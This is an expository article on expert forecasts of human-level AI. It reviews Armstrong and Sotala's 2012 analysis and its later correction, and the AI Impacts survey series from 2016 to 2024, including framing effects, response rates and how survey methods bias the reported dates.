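Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor forecasts even before looking at any data. Psychologists had found that experts tend to do better when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, when they can check their judgement against an objective analysis, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 2040 may have to wait 28 years to find out.

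Armstrong and Sotala examined ten such properties and found only one that clearly favoured AI forecasters, which was that people expect them to make some errors. They considered the lack of feedback the key problem. Forecasters can address the other weaknesses, for example by dividing the problem into parts, fitting a model to existing data or making interim predictions that others can check. Some had done this, but surprisingly many had relied on their feelings.

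Breaking the problem down works only if the forecaster knows what the parts are. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress through "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Video game studios often announce release dates that are too early, but the dates are rarely ridiculous, because the studios know roughly what work remains. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they can state exactly what needs proving. Many forecasters had predicted that AI would arrive once computers performed as many operations per second as a brain. These forecasts assumed that grind would be enough, and they fail if AI also needs new insights.

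This argument is the strongest part of the paper because it doesn't depend on how the predictions were coded. But it gives no reason to expect human-level AI later than the experts do. If experts are bad at this task, AI could also arrive much sooner than they expect, and sceptics who say "not this century" get no more feedback on their predictions than enthusiasts do. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later applied the same kind of analysis to five well-known cases, including Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI.

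### What the 95 predictions seemed to show

According to the 2012 paper, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a very similar spread of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence in the data that expertise helped.

One cynical explanation for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but lets her retire before anyone can check it. Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people expect AI near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the law. The law also implies that older people should predict shorter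 waits, but in a later version of the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a failed prediction from 1990 could have looked at most about 22 years ahead. The fifteen failures also came from the same collection, so the paper partly compared predictions with themselves. If human-level AI does arrive, somebody will probably have predicted it correctly twenty years earlier, in a prediction worded just like the failed ones.

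The records had problems. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from people who know each other and read the same books aren't independent evidence. Muehlhauser also checked a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach, whose name appears in the MIRI data. Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

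### The mislabelled column

In May 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported a more serious problem in a piece titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. She explained that the published spreadsheet didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. It had a column headed "expert authority", one of eight recording how each person had reached a prediction. That column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper.

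The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who offered only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Ben Goertzel, who co-organised the AGI-09 survey, was classed as a non-expert and Darrach as an expert.

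Grace thought the label and real expertise were fairly closely related, with only about ten entries obviously misplaced, though another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. That was still too many to learn much about experts from the result. She didn't have time to sort everyone properly and repeat the analysis. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), blaming a misunderstanding with Armstrong about his coding. He was glad they had published their data, because Grace could not have found the mistake without it.

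Armstrong replaced the comparison with one that used four groups from AI Impacts:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 54% for AGI researchers would be seven predictions and the 27% for other AI researchers would be six. Still, the groups no longer look alike, so the data no longer support the claim that experts are indistinguishable from non-experts. A difference between groups doesn't show which of them is more accurate, however.

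Sotala argued that three other lines of evidence still supported the paper's broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting AI's arrival: experts disagree widely, many past predictions failed, and psychology gives reasons to expect poor judgement. Of these, the disagreement is the best evidence from the data. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and if two dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AI arrives.

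The cluster of dates also remains, because the mislabelled column affected only how Armstrong and Sotala divided the predictions. In the original data, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong's replacement also gives 36%, but for a range about 50% wider, so the cluster looks less striking. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reported that people before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, too short a period for a good test of whether the date keeps receding.

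### The catalogue of surveys

In December 2014, well before Grace reported the error, AI Impacts published short entries on several polls. The following month it brought the surveys together in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). The page gives each survey's sample, results and, where known, response rate, and quotes most of the questions. By its January 2024 update it covered 20 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a broader 2018 count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions, ranging from individual statements to large surveys.

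Five of the polls in the catalogue asked quite different things:

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts | When people could build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 answers | When machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
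| Bruce Klein, 2007 | 888 online responses | When AI would surpass human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| Alexander Kruel, 2011–2012 | 37 interviewees | 10%, 50% and 90% years for AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Medians 2025, 2035 and 2070 |
| Robin Hanson, from about 2012 | About 10 AI experts | How far their own subfield had moved towards human ability in 20 years | Mostly less than 10% of the way |

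Bainbridge surveyed contributors to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were converging. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few respondents worked in AI. The respondents rated a brain-like machine 5.6 out of 10 for its benefit to humanity.

Participants at AI@50 used wireless devices to vote during the conference. The voters included graduate students and prominent researchers, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Muehlhauser's point that many were probably college students. He also thought some people might have read "every aspect of human intelligence" as including consciousness. Müller and Bostrom later published another result that fits this suspicion. When the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 (14%) answered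 "never". The question is different, but the drop from 41% suggests that many sceptics had objected to "every aspect" rather than to thinking machines.

Klein's poll has 888 responses, far more than the other four, but AI Impacts could establish only that they came from "friends" of an unspecified kind. Klein worked for an AI company and for the Singularity Institute, so his friends were probably more interested in AI than most people, and a large sample reduces random error but not this bias.

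AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives medians only for people who answered fully in numbers. About half of Kruel's 37 interviewees worked on AGI. The AGI researchers' median was 2031 and the other AI researchers' was 2062, so the overall median of 2035 depends heavily on whom Kruel chose to interview. Most interviewees seem to have found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction.

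Hanson, an economist, asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the past 20 years, rather than when it would arrive there. About half the answers were between 5% and 10%. At a constant pace, a field that covers 10% in 20 years needs 200 years in total, with 180 still to go. A field that covers 5% needs 400 years in total. Only one of the six people who discussed acceleration thought their field was speeding up.

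Hanson's approach follows Armstrong and Sotala's advice better than the other polls do, since it divides AI into subfields and asks experts about progress they have watched. But to judge that a field has come a tenth of the way, an expert must also know how much remains. Hanson also asked informally over a long period, probably with varying wording, and collected only ten answers. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers similar questions in 2016 and, on a first look at the answers, did not find such long waits.

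### How far apart the groups were

AI Impacts also made its own version of the MIRI data. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that the collectors had missed. The edited version had 65 predictions, down from 95.

It also corrected a bias in how the collectors had counted disagreements. Kurzweil had bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original data included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Leaving out people who doubt that AI will arrive by a given date makes predictions look more optimistic overall than they are.

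AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single dates with up to two years for each person: the latest by which they implied that AI was still less likely than not, and the earliest by which they implied it was more likely than not. Someone who said "AI will not be here by 2080" supplied only a "less likely than not" year. The medians were 2033 for "less likely" and 2037 for "more likely", compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules, so the choice of method moved the median by only a few years.

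Who made the prediction mattered more. Among predictions since 2000, the median "more likely than not" year was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reported that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years and the least optimistic by at least sixty. Futurists gave dates close to those of AGI researchers, and people outside these three groups gave much later ones, but there were only six futurists and six people in the last group.

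As with AGI-09, the gap could mean that AGI researchers knew more or that optimists were more likely to join the field. Grace added that AGI researchers might underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people usually do. She compared the shapes of the groups' curves and found that the three explanations fitted about equally well.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* went further and concluded that experts' forecasts are probably too early, by something on the order of decades. Some selection bias is very plausible, but the 18-year gap is at best a rough upper limit on its size among AGI researchers, and the bias could be much smaller if some of the gap reflects better knowledge. The groups were also small, and a colleague of Grace's had sorted people into them quickly, probably already knowing some of the dates they had predicted. Müller and Bostrom, who gave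 everyone the same questionnaire, found a ten-year gap between their AGI group and the most cited authors.

AI Impacts made another comparison, between surveys and public statements since 2000 by similar kinds of people. Three surveys allowed a direct comparison, with Kruel's interviewees split into two groups:

| Survey group | Survey median | Median of similar public statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
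| Kruel's AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
| Kruel's AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |

For three more surveys, AI Impacts could only say that the median was within the range of comparable statements, and two of those ranges spanned about thirty years. It estimated the overall gap at about a decade on the dataset page and at less than a decade in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*.

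Even these estimates treat the data as more reliable than they are. Kruel's interviewees appear on both sides of the comparison. The figure of 2062 for people like Bainbridge's respondents also conflicts with another table on the same page, which gives that group's median as 2101. If 2101 is right, Bainbridge's survey gave a date 16 years earlier than the public statements did, rather than 23 years later.

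The direction of the gap is more believable than its size. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in two hundred, and publishers are more likely to want the book. Survey respondents don't need that motive to answer. The oldest predictions fit this explanation. All six pre-1980 predictions in AI Impacts' data put AI less than 30 years away, while the median answer in the 1972 poll of computer scientists was 50 years. Some of the six may date from the 1960s, when opinion was more hopeful, which could account for part of the difference.

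## The survey of machine learning authors, 2016, and its repeats

AI Impacts had compared past predictions and found gaps of decades between different kinds of predictors. In 2016 it joined researchers from Oxford and Yale to survey one clearly defined group, the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML. These are two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues emailed all 1,634 people in the group, and 352 (21%) answered in May and June.

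As a group, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Some respondents were asked about every occupation instead, and they gave a 50% chance by 2138, 77 years later.

### Who received the invitation

Researchers were on the 2016 list because they had published a machine learning paper, regardless of their views on human-level AI. By contrast, most of Müller and Bostrom's responses had come from people at conferences the two had organised or hosted, and their invitation had mentioned a book on superintelligence.

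Grace and her colleagues left the survey's subject out of their invitation because, as they explained in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, "researchers with strong views may be more likely to fill out a survey". They also promised confidentiality, offered payment and kept the survey to about twelve minutes. Sceptics had less reason to ignore the invitation, though they could still quit once they saw the questions.

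The drawback of this list is that researchers can publish machine learning papers without thinking about when machines will match people. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years. A third said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive.

To check for non-response bias, the team looked up public information about the respondents and about 399 randomly chosen people who hadn't answered. The paper describes the differences as small. This is fair for region but not for seniority: non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. (The comparison covers 406 respondents rather than 352, perhaps because it includes people who started the survey and didn't finish.)

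Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so the shortage of senior respondents probably didn't change the result much. But this assumes that senior researchers who ignored the survey held similar views to those who answered. Müller and Bostrom had tried a more direct test by pressing non-respondents for their forecasts, but they obtained only three.

### What the survey kept and what it changed

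Grace and her colleagues consulted the earlier expert surveys, which AI Impacts had already catalogued, and took most from Müller and Bostrom.

| | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | The 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | Two conference groups, a national association and the 100 most cited authors | All 2015 authors at two conferences |
| Event | A machine can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
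| Condition | Science continues without major negative disruption | The same |
| Dates | 10%, 50% and 90% years | The same for some people; for others, the chance within 10, 25 and 50 years |
| After HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years | Chance of machines vastly better than humans at all tasks within 2 and 30 years |
| Long-run impact | Probabilities for five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad | The same |
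| Narrower abilities | None | 32 milestones and four occupations |
| Group result | Median of the answers | Average of curves fitted to the answers |

The authors kept the name HLMI and said their definition was meant "to capture the widely-discussed notions of 'human-level AI' or 'general AI'", but they made it "more demanding". Respondents no longer had to decide what "most" professions were or who counted as a typical human. But the new target is extreme. A machine that outperformed people at everything except plumbing would not meet it, nor would one that did everything at twice the cost of a person.

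As the authors pointed out, surveys with definitions that are easier to meet should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. So the gap between Müller and Bostrom's combined 50% year of 2040 and the new figure of 2061 is poor evidence that researchers had become more cautious.

The answers about what would follow HLMI are easier to compare. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey also gave 50% for thirty years, while the AGI group gave 90%.

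The 32 milestones included folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and proving publishable mathematical theorems. Gordon and Helmer had collected forecast dates for many inventions in 1964, and Firschein and colleagues had done so for AI products in 1973, but later surveys of AI researchers had concentrated on human-level AI. Grace and her colleagues expected that many of the milestone forecasts could be checked within ten years, "providing ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts", whereas a forecast for 2061 could not be checked until much later.

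The survey also included questions like those Robin Hanson had been asking informally, in which respondents described recent progress in their own area so that the researchers could extrapolate from it. About two-thirds said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, whereas Hanson had found little sign of acceleration.

### From three answers to a group forecast

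Each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve, for example 10% within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. The team then fitted a gamma curve to each person's points. Let *G*(*t*; *k*, *θ*) be the height of such a curve *t* years after the survey, where *k* controls its shape and *θ* stretches it over time. If a respondent's points are (*t*₁, *p*₁), (*t*₂, *p*₂) and (*t*₃, *p*₃), a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make

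[*G*(*t*₁; *k*, *θ*) − *p*₁]² + [*G*(*t*₂; *k*, *θ*) − *p*₂]² + [*G*(*t*₃; *k*, *θ*) − *p*₃]²

as small as possible. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually misses some of the three points slightly. Every gamma curve also climbs towards 100%. A respondent who sees a 15% chance that HLMI will never arrive therefore gets a curve on which it does arrive eventually, perhaps after many centuries.

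The team then averaged the curves year by year. For *n* respondents, the group's probability of arrival within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = [*G*₁(*t*) + *G*₂(*t*) + … + *Gₙ*(*t*)] / *n*,

and the group's 50% year is the year in which *F* reaches 50%. For HLMI, *F* reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45, which gives 2025 and 2061.

This method gives an estimate of the group's average probability for any year, which the medians of 1972 and 2009 could not. It also makes the early part of the forecast sensitive to a minority. Suppose one respondent in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive within 20 years, and the other nine see no chance of that. The averaged curve would be at 10% after 20 years, although none of the ten thinks the probability is 10%.

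The 2016 results for full automation of labour, the question about occupations, suggest that the group's 10% year is not the date by which a typical respondent saw a 10% chance. The median answers were 50 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 50% chance, while the averaged curve reached 10% after only 20 years and 50% after 122. The averaged curve also includes people who answered fixed-year questions, which may explain part of the difference.

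The paper gives both 2057 and 2061 for HLMI. It calls 2057 a median when comparing the results with another survey, so 2057 is apparently the median of the years in which individual respondents put the chance of HLMI at 50%, while 2061 comes from the averaged curve. The difference is small, but 2057 is the better figure to compare with Müller and Bostrom's survey, which also reported medians of individual answers.

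Forecasts also differed widely by region, which a single curve doesn't show. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. For China and the United States, the countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. If a later survey included a larger share of people educated in Asia, the combined forecast could move earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

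### A year or a probability

Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of two forms. One had fixed-probability questions, like both Oxford surveys. The other had fixed-year questions, which asked for the chance of arrival within 10, 25 and 50 years. They chose the fixed-year format because psychologists who study forecasting use it.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that wording affected answers to every prediction question, and in the pilot studies too, although the choice of question form should not matter.

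For HLMI, the paper graphs the two curves and estimates the effect of the question's form in a regression where the outcome is the logarithm of the years from 2016 to each respondent's 50% year. The coefficient for the fixed-probability form was −0.34. Assuming natural logarithms and a form coded as 0 or 1, people given that form expected a wait about 29% shorter (e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71), after adjusting for region, gender, citations and seniority. An effect at least this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time if the forms made no difference, which is modest evidence on its own.

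*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the much larger survey of 2023. People who answered fixed-probability questions gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, while those who answered fixed-year questions gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057. Respondents received one form or the other at random, so a difference in opinion between the groups is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

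Nobody has established why the fixed-year form produces later dates, but the curve fitting may contribute. A respondent might give HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 25 and 35% within 50. Her 50% date then has to be read from the gamma curve at a point beyond all her answers. On the fixed-probability form, she would have given that date herself.

Since the researchers didn't know which form was more accurate, they gave the two equal weight. This was reasonable, but it means that the published date partly reflects their choice. The combined 50% year in the 2023 survey was 2047. If they had used only the form that Müller and Bostrom used, they would have reported 2040.

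### Every task or every occupation

In the second wording experiment in 2016, most respondents answered a question about HLMI, while a smaller group answered one about "full automation of labor". The smaller group estimated when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They put the 50% year 122 years away, in 2138, compared with 45 years away for HLMI.

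If an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person can also do every job. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, and for any year *t* a consistent person would satisfy

P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The survey found the reverse. The estimates for a 10% chance were also in the wrong order, at 9 years for HLMI and 20 for full automation. The gap appeared again in every repeat of the survey, so it was not a fluke.

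Wording may not be the only cause, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation could give later dates if they feared a war or a collapse in research. But this would delay their 50% year by most of a century only if they thought a very long disruption was quite likely.

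Before reaching the main question, people in the full-automation group also estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have made them more cautious. In 2023, the most common category of answer for the last jobs was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56).

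The authors also suggested that respondents might have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or respondents might have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, although the 2023 question told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

In the 2016 survey, respondents educated in Asia expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 109 years, and those educated in North America expected this in 124. They expected HLMI in 30 and 74 years respectively. By these forecasts, machines would do every task better than people decades before they could do the respondents' own job. AI research involves little physical work, so robotics cannot be the whole explanation for this gap. Perhaps people think of a task as something short with a clear result, and of an occupation as including the judgement to decide what needs doing.

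The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because the organisers changed the wording, the condition about science and the preceding questions at the same time. A follow-up could isolate the cause by adding that condition to half of the full-automation forms, or by asking half the respondents about full automation before the four occupations.

In 2023, AI researchers put full human-level performance at 2047 or 2116, depending on the question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined the answers to both questions and proposed reporting that experts give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting this range is more honest than quoting 2047 alone, because it includes the people who answered about occupations. But the range is wide partly because of confusion over the question,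 and a reader could mistake all of its width for uncertainty about AI.

### Three surveys from 2017 to 2019

Three other groups asked similar questions soon after the 2016 survey. In 2017, Toby Walsh surveyed experts in AI and robotics to compare their views on technological unemployment with those of non-experts. His question about HLMI was almost identical to the one in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 for Walsh's AI experts and 2065 for his roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine learning authors.

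Grace and her colleagues concluded that people outside machine learning would give similar dates for HLMI. Walsh's results support this, since differences of four and eight years are small next to the 44-year gap between respondents educated in Asia and North America. But three groups can agree on nearly the same question and still be sensitive to its wording, so the comparison doesn't help explain the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations.

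Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey is more useful there. They asked about paid work, yet the median 50% year, 2068, was much closer to the 2016 survey's date for HLMI than to its date for full automation. One of their three conferences, ICML, was also a source for the 2016 survey, but they surveyed attendees rather than authors and set an easier target, 99% of paid tasks. The comparison therefore only weakly suggests that mentioning paid work is not enough by itself to add most of a century to the forecast.

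Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, led another in autumn 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*. She and her colleagues invited authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, as well as people who had taken part in 2016. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire, which also covered trust and governance.

If new respondents to a repeat survey give an earlier date, either opinion has changed or a different mix of people has answered. Surveying the same people again, known as a panel design, removes the second explanation, though people willing to answer twice may be more interested in the subject than most.

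The 2019 survey's results on the long-run effect of advanced AI also differed from those of AI Impacts' surveys. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that this effect would be extremely bad, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

### The repeats of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey three times, and later named the series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

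| Survey | Respondents in total | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each date comes from fewer people than the survey's total, because the organisers gave each person only some of the questions to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the questions about HLMI, 774 answered those about full automation, and the rest answered neither.

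For 2022, AI Impacts originally reported an HLMI date of 2059, which became 2060 after changes to the code and data cleaning. It wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. The wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date was only one or two years earlier.

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited people who had published at any of six venues, the original two plus three more conferences and a journal, and 15% of them responded. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions matched those in both earlier surveys. The forecast date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier.

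*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found no notable effect from the added venues, so a real change of opinion is a more likely explanation for this shift than the wider sample. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many people signed two public letters warning about the dangers of AI. The survey had no question about why people's expectations had changed, and many respondents may not have taken the earlier one, so the results can't separate the effect of better systems from that of the publicity.

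Forecasts for narrower abilities moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. We might expect a larger change if respondents had simply concluded that AI was progressing faster. But most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier, while a small change in the expected rate of progress can move a distant date by many years. The general mood may also affect answers about HLMI more than answers about laundry or Atari games.

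Views about what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. The median estimate for thirty years rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The gap between regions looked smaller in 2023, when respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined, but the 2016 survey had compared them only with North Americans.

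The much larger sample of 1,714 forecasts let AI Impacts estimate the average respondent's view more precisely, but individual dates remained as scattered as before. Readers can mistake this precision for agreement. When 671 respondents compared their own view on the timing of HLMI with that of a typical AI researcher, only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot". This is hard to reconcile with the spread of the answers, and may mean that many researchers don't know how much their views differ.

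AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

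The response rate was half that of 2016. A lower response rate doesn't by itself prove bias, but it makes any estimate of the whole field's views depend more on what non-respondents think. Portfolio doesn't give the number of people who answered the question about HLMI. Its figure of 1,489 is for questions about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

The 50% year for HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023, and the one for full automation was 2098, 18 years earlier. The gap between them had shrunk to 56 years, from 104 in 2022, but the authors still couldn't explain it. Across all four surveys, the date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042, but it moved unevenly, with 13 of those years coming between the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

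The latest figure in the series, 2042, was already about 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, and the respondents hadn't seen any of the systems that companies released in 2025 or 2026. According to Portfolio, the authors thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies have published less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to draw up its list. In 2015, a list of conference authors was a good way to reach machine learning researchers without favouring AGI enthusiasts. It now misses more of the people who build the most capable systems, and nobody knows how including their forecasts would have changed the result.

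## What the surveys share and where they differ

This table compares the main surveys from 1964 to 2024.

| Year | Population | Answered | Response rate | Event | Answer format | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | RAND's automation panel | 19 in the last round | Unknown | A machine scores above 150 on an IQ test | 50% and 90% years | 1990 |
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near AI | 67 (63 on this question) | Unknown | Intelligence at adult human level | One date | None (median answer: 50 years) |
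| 2009 | People at an AGI conference | 21 | Unknown | A machine passes the Turing test | 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% years, and a best estimate | 2040 |
| 2011 | People at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence | 35 | 41% | A machine can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 10%, 50% and 90% years | 2050 |
| 2012–2013 | Two conference groups, a Greek association and the 100 most cited authors | 170 | 31% | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical human | 10%, 50% and 90% years | 2040 |
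| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Percentile years, or chances by fixed years | 2061 |
| 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | About 10% | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | 2042 |

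The dates for 2016, 2022 and 2023 come from averaged curves, while the earlier dates are medians. The respondent totals from 2016 on include people who didn't answer the HLMI questions. For 2022, AI Impacts lists only 461 people who did.

The organisers asked different people about different events and combined the answers in different ways, so the last column is not a single forecast that researchers revised over sixty years.

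### Different events

The surveys' definitions of human-level AI range from reaching a given score on an IQ test to outperforming every worker, with passing a Turing test and doing most jobs in between. Only the definitions from 2016 onwards include cost.

AGI-09 gives some idea of how much the choice of event can change a forecast, because it asked the same people about several events. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* lists their median years for a 50% chance as 2030 for passing a third-grade exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-level research, a range of 15 years. The forecasts in the two Oxford surveys differ by only ten years, so their different definitions could account for the whole gap.

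Logic also limits how some of the dates can fit together. If a machine can't do B without being able to do A, a consistent forecaster must accept, for any year *t*, that

P(A by *t*) ≥ P(B by *t*).

Müller and Bostrom thought a machine that met their definition could very likely pass a classic Turing test. Anyone who agreed should expect machines to pass the test by the time they master most professions, or very soon after. Yet the median date for passing the test was 2040 at AGI-09, and nearly four years later the median date for mastering most professions was also 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's AGI group. Opinion may have become more optimistic, or the two groups may have differed. Some respondents may also have rejected the link between the two abilities, as several people at AGI-09 did when they predicted that machines would do Nobel-level science before they could convincingly imitate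 a person.

The dates are even harder to compare when surveys attach conditions to their questions, such as that science continues undisturbed. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 under that condition, but sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule it out by then. A survey with the condition would record 2040 as her 50% year, but her overall probability for 2040 is 0.9 × 50% = 45%, so her actual 50% year is later.

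Only the last four surveys in the table asked the same question about the same event. Their forecast dates can therefore be compared over time, though the list of people invited changed in 2023.

### Whom the organisers asked, and who answered

Selection bias depends on whom the organisers invite and non-response bias on who replies, so a survey can have a lot of one and none of the other. If everyone at AGI-09 had filled in the form, there would have been no non-response bias, but the results would still have described only people who go to AGI conferences. The 2016 team invited every author at two large conferences, whatever they thought of AGI, and 79% didn't answer.

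Readers can calculate how far non-response could skew a survey's result. Suppose the organisers invite 100 researchers, 30 answer, and 15 of those 30 say that human-level AI will arrive before 2040. The headline would be "half of researchers", but from the survey alone, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 70 would have agreed, to 85%, if all of them would have.

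More generally, let *r* be the fraction of invited people who answer and *s* the fraction of those who give a particular answer. The share among everyone invited then lies between

*rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*).

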